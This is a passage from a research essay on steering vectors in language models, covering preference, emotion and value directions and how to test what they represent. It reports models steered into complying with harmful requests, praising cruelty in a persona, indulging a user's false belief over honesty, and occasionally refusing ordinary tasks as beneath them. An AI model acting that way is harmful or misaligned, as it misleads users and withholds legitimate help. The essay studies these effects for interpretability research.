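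Steering during open-ended conversation gives a similar result. The researchers gave Gemma the cruel persona prompt and asked what makes a meaningful life. Without steering, it declined to play the part and recommended empathy and growth. At a dose of 0.05, it answered in character and praised betrayal and well-timed misfortune. On prompts that invited self-reflection, a judge's rating of how evil the replies were rose from 3.14 to 4.9 at a dose of 0.03. With no persona prompt, the rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every dose. The vector therefore seems to strengthen whichever character is active, and doesn't carry evil itself.

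The vector seems to do more than that. When the researchers applied it to a harmless task, the cruel persona chose that task. Otherwise, steering should have pushed the persona towards harmful tasks whichever task they steered. Both findings would make sense if the vector meant something like "this is good" from the current character's point of view. Applying it to one task would make that task attractive, and applying it throughout a conversation would make the character more willing to continue as it is. Willingness doesn't fully describe the effect, though, because the default assistant sometimes turned down work as beneath it at high positive doses.

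At a dose of 0.05, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65% without a persona prompt. But the same vector also makes the model choose harmless tasks when researchers apply it to those. As with the rat and the wooden wedge, the choice depends on what is on offer. Someone who saw only the result for harmful requests might miss this and conclude that the assistant had a suppressed liking for harm.

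The evidence also comes mainly from one model. At the layers used for steering, the probe predicted utilities slightly better in Qwen than in Gemma (correlations of 0.946 and 0.874), but steering changed the probability of choosing a task by only 0.06 in Qwen, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The Qwen test used just ten pairs, so the estimate is rough, but doses up to 2.0 didn't help. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and this may weaken the effect of adding a single direction. Qwen's direction therefore meets only two of the researchers' three requirements, although, as with the depth-selective sites in MT, the failure doesn't show that the direction lacks information about preference.

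The vector is also not the only one that predicts Gemma's preferences. Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's recorded activity, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well as the original. On unfamiliar topics their accuracy collapsed after the first removal, so the original direction generalises best. But the next direction tracked preferences under other persona prompts nearly as well (a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the original). The researchers claim only that a direction with these properties exists.

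### Thirty-five emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with vectors for emotions and wanted to know whether these affected what Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. Pairing the 64 activities described earlier in every combination, in both orders, gave 4,032 questions. The resulting Elo scores ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were on the words describing it. An activity's Elo score correlated positively with activation of the "blissful" vector (0.71) and negatively with activation of the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

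The researchers then steered with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, on the descriptions of half the activities. The dose was 0.5, about eight times the largest in Gilg and colleagues' main steering test on Gemma. The "blissful" vector had an effect of +212 points, and the "hostile" one had an effect of −303. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77% of comparisons, and a deficit of 303 means winning about 15%.

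The pattern across all 35 vectors is more informative. The more positively a vector's activity correlated with preference in the unsteered model, the more steering with that vector raised the scores. The correlation between the two was 0.85. As in MT, recordings made without intervention predicted the direction of each intervention's effect. All the vectors had the same relative dose, so general damage from a large addition can't explain why some raised the scores and others lowered them.

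However, the 35 vectors aren't independent tests, because they differ from one another mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. The main axis of variation accounts for 26% of their differences and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness. If every vector affected choices only through this pleasantness component, the correlation across vectors could be just as high, but the experiment would have tested one evaluative direction 35 times and would show nothing specific to bliss or hostility. Researchers could check this by removing the pleasantness component from each vector and steering with the remainder.

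The "loving" vector from the painting case may carry a general manner of speaking as well as kindness to someone who needs it. Its activity increased just before the reply in all eight conversations that Sofroniew and colleagues used to compare the user's feelings with the assistant's. One was about a boring sales report and another about 3,000-year-old honey, neither of which calls for much compassion.

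The researchers also list the words that each vector most directly promotes and suppresses. The "loving" vector promotes words including "loved" and "treasure", and suppresses words including "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly". The suppressed words express doubt, which the steered reply about the paintings lacked. Kindness might have outweighed honesty in that reply, or the vector might have made scepticism less likely in any reply, even one where nobody's feelings are involved. Characters in love stories probably don't use such words often, so the averaging would pick up their absence along with the affection.

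### Approval and agreement

In the indulgent reply about the paintings, the model was kind to the user but also agreed with them. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found that approval and agreement are hard to separate inside a model. They gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements of value, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and had it support or oppose each one. They then took the direction along which its activity varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's support for the statements. They call it the valence-assent axis, where valence is how good something seems and assent is agreement that a claim is true.

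Steering along the axis made the model judge news headlines as more positive, even though the model answered with the letters M and N instead of A and B. Steering also made it prefer "correct" to "incorrect" when the prompt offered no meaningful context. In a control test, steering had no reliable effect on the choice between "apple" and "banana", whereas a vector that disturbed every choice would have changed that one too.

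Steering along the axis also changed the model's answers to factual questions, and the model changed its arguments to match. Asked about toads and frogs, it listed their differences and answered "no" when steered one way, but cited their shared classification and answered "yes" when steered the other way. Lu and colleagues found the effects on value judgments and headlines in all eight models they tested. Steering against the truth also made all eight more likely to give a consistent argument from false premises.

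The value and truth axes that Lu and colleagues compare overlap substantially but are not the same, although they describe the alignment as nearly perfect. They built the truth axis from statements about alphabetical order, such as "a" coming before "b", and measured where each statement fell on both axes. The positions correlated at 0.995. But if the model's activity forms one cluster for statements it accepts and another for those it rejects, any two directions that separate the clusters well will give a correlation near 1. The correlation between the directions themselves was 0.64, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.38. For an axis built from pleasant and unpleasant words, the correlation between directions was 0.56 in Qwen2.5-14B.

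They may share something closer to the model's agreement with a statement than to the statement's truth. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the axis almost perfectly separated statements the model labeled right from those it labeled wrong (0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but was much worse at separating true statements from false ones (0.719). In the largest model, the axis separated statements slightly better by truth than by the model's own answers.

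An increase in support for legal abortion could therefore mean that the model's view of abortion has changed or that the model has become more likely to agree with anything. Comparing its support for "Abortion should be legal" and "Abortion should be illegal" would distinguish the two explanations. Support for the statements should move in opposite directions if the vector changes the view, but rise for both if it increases agreement in general. Lu and colleagues found that steering raised the model's average support across varied statements, which fits a general increase in agreement. But agreement can't be the whole explanation, because choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" involves no claim to agree with.

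Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) did reverse the question in *The Value Axis*, and their results show how misleading a label can be. They used conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and is told after each attempt whether it succeeded. They built a vector from the change in Qwen3-8B's activity once the assistant had satisfied the rule. When they amplified it on maths problems, the model answered "yes" more often when asked whether its solution was correct and less often when asked whether it was incorrect, so the vector did more than promote agreement. It also made the model less likely to go back and try another approach. But when the researchers applied it to the words for one option in a list, the model didn't pick that option more often. "Value" here has its reinforcement learning meaning, an estimate of how well things are going. Unlike the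 preference vector, this vector doesn't seem to mark one option as better than another.

### Why many vectors can produce one behaviour

A vector can reliably change an answer even if most of the vector has nothing to do with that change. Suppose a residual stream had only three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the log-odds of an answer were 2h₁ + h₂. Adding (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) or (0.5, 1, 7) would raise the log-odds by 2. The first two vectors are at right angles to each other, and most of the third vector's length comes from its change to h₃, which doesn't affect this answer.

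Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state the general argument. For small doses, steering changes the model's outputs by roughly αJv, where J is the matrix that says how each output responds to a small change in each number of the residual stream. If v₀ is a vector for which Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the outputs. If such a v₀ exists, there are infinitely many vectors that the outputs can't distinguish.

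The number of dimensions available to the irrelevant component v₀ depends on what the researchers measure. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. If a study records one log-odds on each of 100 questions, J has only 100 rows, so a small dose of any vector from a space of at least 3,996 dimensions could be added without changing any of the answers. Adding varied questions gives J more rows and leaves fewer dimensions for v₀.

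Venkatesh and Kurapath make the stronger claim that this holds for the scores of every possible next word, but their evidence is less convincing. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, and compared each vector with the same vector plus a random one at right angles to it. Classifiers rated the traits in the two sets of replies almost equally, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. But both sets came from steered models, so the difference would also be small if neither vector did much. This is a real possibility in one case, where two sentiment vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54) but gave similar ratings.

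The word scores did change. For formality in Qwen, steering moved them by a distance of 43.7, and adding a random vector of the same size at right angles to the steering vector moved them by another 40.9. The steered replies were therefore equivalent in measured formality but different in other ways. This undermines the inference from "this vector makes replies formal" to "this vector is the model's representation of formality". It also suggests testing vectors with more than one measurement, because a component that doesn't affect one may be easy to detect with another.

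Results from Gilg and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained a separate preference vector for each of seven personas in Gemma. The vectors were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.09, yet each predicted the other personas' preferences better than the similarity between the personas would suggest. So vectors that look unrelated can capture much of the same information.

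### Random vectors, unrelated questions and new contexts

The most common control is a random vector of the same size. It rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that strength would change the answer. Reblitz-Richardson's rerun on Llama-3.1-8B showed that the sizes need to match.

Having a larger effect than a random vector is easy, however. Gemma-3-27B's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, and a random direction in that space typically has a cosine of only about 0.014 with any given direction. If the answer depends on a linear readout, a random vector will typically have between 1% and 2% of the effect of a vector that points along that readout. So an effect larger than a random vector's shows that the direction matters, but not what it means. A stricter control is a vector made by the same method from an irrelevant contrast, such as stories set in different kinds of weather.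 The other emotion vectors serve as this control in the experiment on Claude, though only for properties on which they differ.

Asking the model unrelated questions tests what else the vector changes. These questions are most useful when the possible explanations predict different answers. For the painting case, the table shows the answers to expect under each of three explanations of what the "loving" vector might carry.

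| Question | If it carries kindness | If it carries agreement | If it carries less doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user believes their paintings foretell the future | Indulges the belief | Indulges the belief | Indulges the belief |
| A user calls their own good paintings worthless | Contradicts the user warmly | Agrees | Accepts the claim |
| "Is this advertisement's claim true?" | No change | "Yes" more often | "Yes" more often |
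| "Is this advertisement's claim false?" | No change | "Yes" more often | "No" more often |

The original question can't distinguish the three because they all lead to the same reply. A user who belittles their own work serves the same purpose as the chamber without food. Agreeing with that user is no longer kind, so the model has to either agree or be kind.

A vector should also keep its meaning in new contexts, such as other topics, languages and personas. The preference vector worked well with prompted personas. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, the vector from the ordinary assistant barely correlated with the sadist's preferences (−0.10). A name that fits a vector in one version of a model may not fit it after further training.

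The results may not fit just one column of the table. A vector averaged from hundreds of stories can carry some kindness, some agreement and some credulity, and the mixture may matter more for some questions than for others. Researchers could split the "loving" vector, as Gao and colleagues split theirs, by removing whatever it shares with a direction for agreement and a direction for doubt. If the remainder still made replies kinder but no longer made the model endorse a prophecy, credulity would explain the original result without the need to assume a conflict between kindness and honesty.

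## Testing for two competing values

Even if further tests showed that the "loving" vector represents only kindness, they wouldn't show that kindness competes with honesty. Competition requires two considerations that can vary separately and favor different replies. Steering could also make the reply to the painter more indulgent or more blunt by raising or lowering a single quantity.

### One scale or two

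Consider again a request that might do harm, which the model either accepts or declines. The model might have a single scale that runs from "comply" to "decline". It gives the request a score s, and declines more often the further s lies above a threshold θ:

log-odds of declining = s − θ

Or it might represent harm H and benefit B separately and subtract one from the other:

log-odds of declining = wH·H − wB·B

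In the earlier example, with H = 4, B = 8 and weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the log-odds are 3.2 − 4 = −0.8 and the model declines 31% of the time. A one-scale model gives the same rate if the request scores 3.2 and the threshold is 4. The 4 is a fixed threshold in the one-scale model, but in the two-value model it is this request's benefit multiplied by its weight (0.5 × 8).

Now steer at dose α with a vector that moves s by m per unit of dose in the first model, or H by n in the second:

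one scale: (s − θ) + α·m

two values: (wH·H − wB·B) + α·wH·n

If m equals wH·n, the two curves are identical at every dose. A dose that adds 1.6 to the log-odds raises both models from 31% to 69%, and the opposite dose lowers both from 31% to 8%. Lu and colleagues moved judgments in both directions along the valence-assent axis, which could be the single scale.

Some vectors can't distinguish between the two models, however researchers use them. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for Chinese social values from dilemmas in which one option upholds a value and the other gives it up, for example for personal gain. If the language model represents the value along e₁ and personal gain along e₂, the vector is roughly e₁ − e₂. Adding it strengthens the value and also weakens personal gain as a consideration.

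### Where the two models differ

The obvious test is to change one stake at a time, as the researchers who stimulated the cingulate cortex did with food and air puffs. If we double the benefit, the two-value model's log-odds of declining fall to 3.2 − 8 = −4.8, so it almost never declines. A model that measures only harm still declines 31% of the time.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, varied the stakes in this way for honesty and kindness. They told a language model how many stars out of five a speaker would privately give a listener's cake, and asked which of eight remarks the speaker would make. Changing the number of stars changes which remark is most honest, but not which is kindest. The researchers then fitted a cognitive model with separate weights for being informative, for being kind, and for appearing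 to strike a particular balance between the two. The weights shifted as expected when a prompt asked for informative or kind answers. They also predicted held-out answers with about half the squared error of randomly chosen parameters (0.03 against 0.06). But this comparison doesn't test whether a single scale could explain the answers, because the cognitive model has separate terms for information and kindness whatever its parameters are.

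A single scale could also take benefit into account. The model might compute a net score for how much the request should be declined directly from the request. Changing either stake would then change the score, and the choices would look the same as those of a two-value model. But a request with H = 9 and B = 16 also has log-odds of −0.8, so a net-scale model would treat it the same as the original request once it had computed the score, while a two-value model would still register that both considerations are stronger than in the original. The table compares a net scale with two values for the original request.

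| Change | One net scale | Two values |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify harm alone, adding 1.6 to the log-odds | 69% | 69% |
| Amplify harm and benefit by amounts that cancel | 31%, and nothing else changes | 31%, but both considerations are stronger |
| Remove the harm unit | The same probability for every request | 2%, and still varies with benefit |
| Remove the benefit unit | The same probability for every request | 96%, and still varies with harm |
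| Use a request with H = 9 and B = 16 | 31%, with the same hesitation | 31%, and hesitation may differ |

Removing the units is the clearest test. On a net scale, "harm" and "benefit" are two names for one axis, so removing either leaves a score that no longer depends on the request. Subtracting a vector isn't enough for this test, since it shifts the score by the same amount for every request.

When the researcher amplifies both considerations, the choice is the same in both models, so they need a second measurement. Psychologists compare two measurements using state-trace analysis. For a language model, one could record how often it declines and how many warnings its replies contain, then plot one against the other across many requests and doses. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains that if a single score drives both measurements, the points should fall on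 one line. Points away from the line suggest at least two underlying quantities. The analysis usually assumes that each measurement only rises or only falls as the score increases, and *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* adds that points away from the line could also mean this assumption is wrong. A language model may also add warnings just because it has read about a danger, even if that danger played no part in its decision, so each stake has to affect the choice as well as the warnings.

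*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tried to shift two values at once, though with prompts instead of steering vectors. For pairs of similar values, the effects roughly added up. When the prompt told a model to strongly reject two opposed values, one often fell sharply while the other fell only a little or rose slightly. A single scale with the opposed values at its two ends would explain this, because moving away from one end means moving towards the other. Another explanation may be that it is hard to write a short reply that rejects both conformity and pleasure.

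The results of all these tests depend on which layer the experimenter steers. A model could represent harm and benefit separately in its early layers, subtract one from the other, and pass only the difference to later layers. An experimenter who steers after the subtraction will find one scale even though two values competed earlier.

### Hesitation and mixed feelings

Hesitation can come from two competing values or from a single score close to a threshold, because any close decision is hard. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that, in content moderation, people took longer to choose between two posts when they were similarly offensive. Six reasoning models also wrote more reasoning in those cases. Both explanations predict these results.

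A language model that weighs two values can behave differently from one that uses a single net score when both stakes rise by the same amount. When people choose between rewards, the total matters as well as the difference. *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards* cites earlier work showing this and adds support. *Value-based decision making via sequential sampling with hierarchical competition and attentional modulation* reports that people chose faster when the two values had a larger sum, and that a model based on perfect subtraction did not capture this effect at all. If a language model's reasoning became longer or shorter when both stakes rose equally, that would be hard to explain with a single net score.

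The opposite result would be only weak evidence against two values, since a model with two values might subtract them exactly and pass on only the difference. Even a positive result might have another cause. *Judging the difficulty of perceptual decisions* describes the same effect when people judged which of two colour decisions was easier. Telling them the dominant colour in each patch largely removed the effect, so it seems to have come from how they gathered evidence.

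A neutral answer is ambiguous in a similar way. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* points out that a person who rates robots near the middle of a scale from negative to positive may have no strong feelings, or may have strong feelings both ways. Some people say that they have mixed feelings even though they chose the midpoint, according to *Beyond the bipolar*. Psychologists therefore ask for a positive rating P and a negative rating N separately. *The path of ambivalence* combines them as

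ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

Ratings of 1 and 1 give an ambivalence of 1, while ratings of 4 and 4 give 4, although the difference is zero in both cases. A single rating can't separate these cases, so when GPT-4o chose "No preference" between lives in different countries, its answer could have meant either indifference or conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes a model of choice that treats the two as different responses. Researchers could offer language models both "torn" and "indifferent" as answers, and check whether "torn" becomes more common than "indifferent" as both stakes rise.

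### Ten values on one axis

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find separate values inside a model. Che and Wu used ten values: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy, autonomy, fairness, wellbeing, non-manipulation, transparency and compliance with the operator's rules. They wrote 379 requests that each set two of these values against each other, covering 16 pairings. In one request, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest tonight without professional help, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness. In another, a user wants a glowing review of a cousin's café but has never been there.

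In the main prediction test, the system prompt said which of the two values should come first, and the researchers tried both orders. Another model, Kimi K2.6, then scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value. The judged margin is the difference between the two scores.

For each pair, Che and Wu found a direction in the model's activity that predicted the margin. They extracted the main axis A that these directions shared and gave each value i a fixed number λᵢ, called its loading. They chose the loadings so that

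direction for i against j ≈ (λᵢ − λⱼ)·A

This makes it possible to predict conflicts that nobody has labelled. Suppose conflicts with helpfulness show that honesty's loading is 0.7 higher than helpfulness's, and privacy's is 0.5 higher than helpfulness's. Honesty's loading must then be 0.2 higher than privacy's, which gives a direction for conflicts between honesty and privacy.

The researchers tested this by leaving out one pair at a time. In five models, the composed directions distinguished replies favouring one value from those favouring the other with average scores of 0.69 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Qwen2.5-7B, they also steered with the directions at layer 12. They set the activity along the direction to a fixed high or low level, rather than adding a vector, and measured how much the judged margin changed between the two levels. Across eight pairs, the average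 change was 42.8 points for the composed directions, 59.0 for directions fitted to each pair's own labels, and 3.2 for random ones. The composed directions moved the margin the intended way in all eight pairs.

We would expect these results if the model represented each value and compared the two in each conflict. They are hard to explain if the model has a separate, unrelated habit for each pair of values.

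However, the algebra doesn't require separate values. Che and Wu define the potential of value i on a given request as

Pᵢ = λᵢ·z

where z is the model's position along the shared axis. The loadings are constants, so only z changes between requests. If z doubles, all ten potentials double. Honesty can't become stronger while helpfulness stays the same, as competing values require. The predicted margin is (λᵢ − λⱼ)·z, which is a one-scale model with a different multiplier for each pair.

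The size of the multiplier hardly matters, because within a pair the multiplier can only reverse the ranking of replies or leave it unchanged. In Qwen2.5-14B, the loadings of honesty and privacy differed by only 0.007, yet the method scored 0.93 on that pair. In the steering test, the loadings determined only which way to push along the axis, so the composed directions for the eight pairs were all close to one vector or its reverse. In a separate test on ten pairs, steering along the shared axis swung the margin by 52.1 points on average, compared with 50.4 for each pair's own direction. Allowing a second axis changed prediction accuracy by at most 0.017 in the five pairs tested.

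The axis mainly contrasts helpfulness and autonomy with the values that Che and Wu call protective, such as privacy, fairness and harmlessness. In all five models, the nine directions for conflicts with helpfulness or autonomy had projections between 0.33 and 0.65 on the axis. For conflicts between two protective values, the projections were between 0.00 and 0.32 in absolute value. The axis therefore looks much like the single scale from "comply" to "decline".

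The shared axis's weakness among protective values has two possible interpretations. Loadings learned from the original ten pairs put honesty and fairness on the wrong side of privacy, which is a failure of composition. But in two models, the fitted direction for fairness against privacy was almost unrelated to the shared axis. If that direction is reliable, these models settle conflicts between fairness and privacy using something other than the shared axis, which is some evidence of a second dimension.

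The axis might also have measured refusal. To check, Che and Wu computed a refusal direction from 434 replies in which Qwen2.5-7B disengaged completely. This direction partly aligned with the shared axis (cosine 0.3 to 0.5), but after they removed it, the axis kept most of its ability to predict the margin. The composed directions also worked on Mistral-7B, which refused only five times in 15,160 replies. So the axis predicts more than flat refusals, though it could still measure how cautiously the model complies. Removing the refusal direction tested only prediction, so it doesn't show how much of the steering effect came from refusals.

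The scores from Kimi K2.6 could help to distinguish the two models, but Che and Wu analyse only the margin between each reply's two scores. A reply that scores 90 for both values has the same margin as one that scores 10 for both. They also exclude replies with margins of less than 15 points from the main prediction tests, which removes 54% of the Qwen replies to the six pairs of protective values added later. Plotting one score against the other would give a state-trace plot. If steering could raise the privacy score by different amounts at the same autonomy score, one scale wouldn't be enough.

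With many values, the results of the same test form a table. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates how much steering along each value's direction changes every value's score. Suppose all the vectors act only through the same scale. If vector j moves the scale by mⱼ, and the score for value k responds to the scale at a rate cₖ, the entry for j and k is mⱼ·cₖ. Every row is then a multiple of every other row. Two rows that clearly aren't multiples of each other would show that the vectors change at least two things. The vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics that moved both scores the same way suggest a single scale. Xu and Sun also cite work on eleven models in which directions for six moral systems could substitute for one another.

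### Schwartz's circle in steering vectors

A single scale can't represent every relation psychologists have found between human values. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle according to the goals they serve. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) support each other, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict.

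*Steering Geometry* tests whether steering vectors have the same circular arrangement. The researchers built vectors for 20 values from pairs of answers, one expressing the value and one neutral, and subtracted the vectors' average from each. The theory puts neighbouring values 18 degrees apart, so the cosine should be about 0.95 between neighbours' vectors and −1 between opposites'. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has had no instruction tuning, the best method gave a correlation of 0.51 with the predicted cosines, and contrastive activation addition gave 0.46.

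Vectors that the researchers optimised directly to produce the target answers showed almost no such arrangement, with correlations of 0.12 or less. Yet in Qwen, most of these vectors steered nearly as well as the others. In Llama-3.1-8B they were generally weaker, so the comparison there is less well matched.

The researchers also steered towards one value and tested the model on each of the others. Vectors built from average activity tended to help neighbouring values more than opposed ones, and the effect declined with distance around the circle. In Llama, the correlation with the predicted decline was between 0.43 and 0.99 for these vectors and negative for the optimised ones. The researchers describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposed ones. But they first subtract each vector's average effect and each value's average gain, so a negative result may only mean that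 an opposed value gained less than expected. Also, each test question offers one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral, so the model never has to choose between, for example, self-direction and conformity. The test therefore can't show that these two values push the model towards opposite answers to the same question.

Even a single scale could produce a correlation this high. If the vectors encoded only one distinction, with ten neighbouring values at one end and the other ten at the opposite end, every cosine would be 1 within each half of the circle and −1 between the halves. The correlation with Schwartz's predictions would be about 0.55, slightly higher than the best result in the study. The average similarity would also fall steadily with distance around the circle, because values further apart are more likely to be in different halves.

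Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, give better evidence of more than one dimension. For each of ten values, they built one vector from replies the model gave without instructions and another from replies it gave when told to prioritise that value. The components shared by each pair of vectors formed an arrangement much like Schwartz's circle. Two dimensions explained 72.5% of the variation, and the values clustered into his four broad groups. The differences between the paired vectors did not form a circle.

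This result also makes it harder to say that the model holds the values. The same arrangement appears whether the model expresses a value by default or because a prompt tells it to, so it may reflect what the model knows about human values. The vectors in *Steering Geometry* come mostly from arguments written by people, who tend to defend benevolence and universalism on similar grounds. A model that predicts such arguments well would learn which values go together. The arrangement also became less clear after instruction tuning, even though tuning gives an assistant its usual priorities. The best correlation was 0.51 in the base model and 0.33 in the tuned one. Because the base model has learned to continue text by all kinds of authors, the arrangement is more easily explained as knowledge of human values than as values of its own.

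The priorities that models express don't always follow the circle. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared ten models' answers to a values questionnaire with their answers to dilemmas. From the questionnaire to the dilemmas, benevolence rose in relative priority in all ten models while universalism fell in eight, and tradition rose in all ten while conformity fell in nine. The two values in each pair are neighbours on the circle, so by Schwartz's theory they should tend to rise and fall together. Zhang and colleagues didn't examine these models' internal vectors, but their results suggest caution in inferring priorities from the arrangement of vectors.

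Researchers could use a persona to distinguish a model's knowledge of the circle from the values that guide its choices. They could prompt the model to play someone who loves novelty and family tradition equally and sees no tension between them, then steer it towards novelty. If the character's support for tradition fell, the vector would be imposing the usual human opposition between the two values on a character who doesn't share it.

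## What a dose-response curve adds

Steering studies often repeat an experiment at several doses and plot how often the model gives the steered answer. The plot usually rises smoothly. A graded effect is a traditional sign of causation, but steering experiments already show causation well. The harder question is what the vector represents in the model, and a smooth rise doesn't settle that, even when more of the "loving" vector seems to produce more loving answers.

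### The biological gradient

The classic argument for looking at doses comes from medicine. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill asked when we can conclude that something in the environment causes an illness associated with it. One of the nine features he considered was a biological gradient, or dose-response curve. Among doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 in non-smokers, 0.57 in those who smoked 1–14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15–24 and 2.27 at 25 or more. To explain this pattern by some other part of smokers' lives, such as their diet, we would have to suppose that it also gets worse as the number of cigarettes rises.

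Hill thought that a higher death rate in light smokers than in heavy ones would weaken the case, though not necessarily destroy it. He also warned that the dose is often hard to measure satisfactorily, and that none of his nine features is indisputable evidence or an absolute requirement.

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) gives gradients less weight than Hill did. In its simplified example, tuberculosis is more common among people who drink more alcohol. If heavier drinkers also live in more crowded homes, crowding could produce the gradient even if alcohol had no effect. A real cause may also lack a gradient because it acts only above a threshold, as allergens can.

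In a steering experiment, the researcher sets the dose and keeps the prompt the same, so nothing like crowding can vary along with the dose. A single comparison between the steered and unsteered probabilities already shows that the vector changed the answer. However, different components of the vector can still vary together. If the "loving" vector contains some kindness, some agreement and some loss of doubt, doubling the dose doubles all three, so a rising curve can't show which one changed the answer.

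### Why most vectors give a smooth curve

Let L be the log-odds of an answer without steering, and suppose that steering adds κ for each unit of dose α. Then

log-odds = L + κα

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(L + κα))

If κ is not zero, the probability follows a smooth S-shaped curve. It reaches 50% at a dose of −L/κ, where the slope is κ/4. Since L is known from the unsteered model, κ is the only new number the curve provides. With a linear readout, κ is the overlap between the steering vector and the readout, which can be positive or negative whatever the vector represents.

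If a model declines a request 31% of the time, its log-odds of declining are L = −0.8. A vector with κ = 0.8 adds 0.8 to the log-odds per unit of dose, which raises the refusal rate to 50%, 69% and 83% at doses of 1, 2 and 3. A vector with a tenth of that κ produces the same rates at ten times the doses, as long as the log-odds keep changing at a constant rate.

Comparing the curves for several requests is more informative than examining one curve. If steering adds a response bias or an input bias, κ is the same for every request, but if it increases the weight on harm, κ is twice as large for a request with twice the harm.

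Averaging over questions can also hide how the answer to each one changes. Suppose a model switches abruptly from one answer to the other on every question, but at a different dose each time. The proportion of switched answers will rise smoothly even though no answer changed gradually. Researchers who want to know whether an effect is gradual therefore need to plot each question separately.

### Raising, lowering and levelling off

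If steering adds a constant, raising and lowering the unit by the same amount should have equal and opposite effects on the log-odds. The changes in probability can still be unequal. From 31%, adding 1.6 to the log-odds raises the probability by 38 points, while subtracting 1.6 lowers it by only 23. Researchers should therefore look for asymmetry in log-odds rather than in probabilities.

A real asymmetry between steering up and steering down can help identify what a unit represents. Suppose a model represents harm as a quantity that can't fall below zero. Lowering it should make the model less likely to decline a dangerous request but shouldn't affect a request to bake a cake, which has no harm to remove. Raising it should make the model more likely to decline both. A vector that only lowers the tendency to refuse would instead change the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for both requests.

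Every probability curve levels off near 100%, so this kind of saturation is uninformative. A plateau in the log-odds is more interesting, but it can also have a general cause. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. As the dose grows, the steering vector takes up more of this length and the prompt takes up less. Eventually, increasing the dose or changing the prompt makes almost no difference. If the log-odds level off while the model's answers still depend on the benefit of the request, it's more likely that the signal for harm has reached its maximum.

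### Matching a dose to a change in the question

Researchers in the MT experiments measured the effect of a current as an equivalent change in the dots, and this equivalent can vary with circumstances. *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* gives an example from monkeys judging which way a cylinder of dots is turning. At one site, the current had the same effect as adding 0.023 degrees of binocular disparity in the direction the neurons preferred. The equivalent was 0.027 degrees when the monkey expected a small reward and 0.019 degrees when it expected a large one, about 30% less.

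A change like this can help us interpret a steering vector. In the earlier example, a push of 1.6 towards declining was equivalent to 2 extra units of harm, because the weight on harm was 0.8. If an instruction to take harm more seriously doubles the weight to 1.6, the same push is equivalent to only 1 unit. But if the vector instead adds 2 units to the harm that the model represents, it is still equivalent to 2 units, because the new weight applies to the added harm as well.

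If an instruction makes the model's choices depend more steeply on harm and the equivalent amount stays the same, that is evidence for an input bias. A smaller equivalent amount is harder to interpret, because the instruction might have strengthened the model's signal for harm before the steered layer. An addition at that layer would then have less effect relative to that signal. Something similar may have happened in the monkeys, if the larger reward strengthened the visual signal that the current combined with.

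### Stronger currents and faster pulses

The original experiments in MT used a current of 10 µA, which shifted the monkeys' judgments towards the direction that the stimulated neurons responded to most strongly. Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome (1993) varied the strength of the current and the frequency of its pulses. According to Cicmil and Krug, 80 µA removed the directional bias and made the monkeys worse at the task.

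An experimenter who had tried only 80 µA would have found that stimulating MT disrupts judgments of motion, but would have had no evidence that a group of neurons there signals one particular direction. If they had tried only 10 µA, they would have found the signal but might have expected a stronger current to produce a larger bias.

Cicmil and Krug suggest that the strong current added noise and may have spread beyond the chosen site. This would make sense in an area where moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre can eliminate the bias. A current that reaches columns with different preferred directions activates signals that partly cancel each other. Experiments in the orbitofrontal cortex also supported different conclusions at low and high currents.

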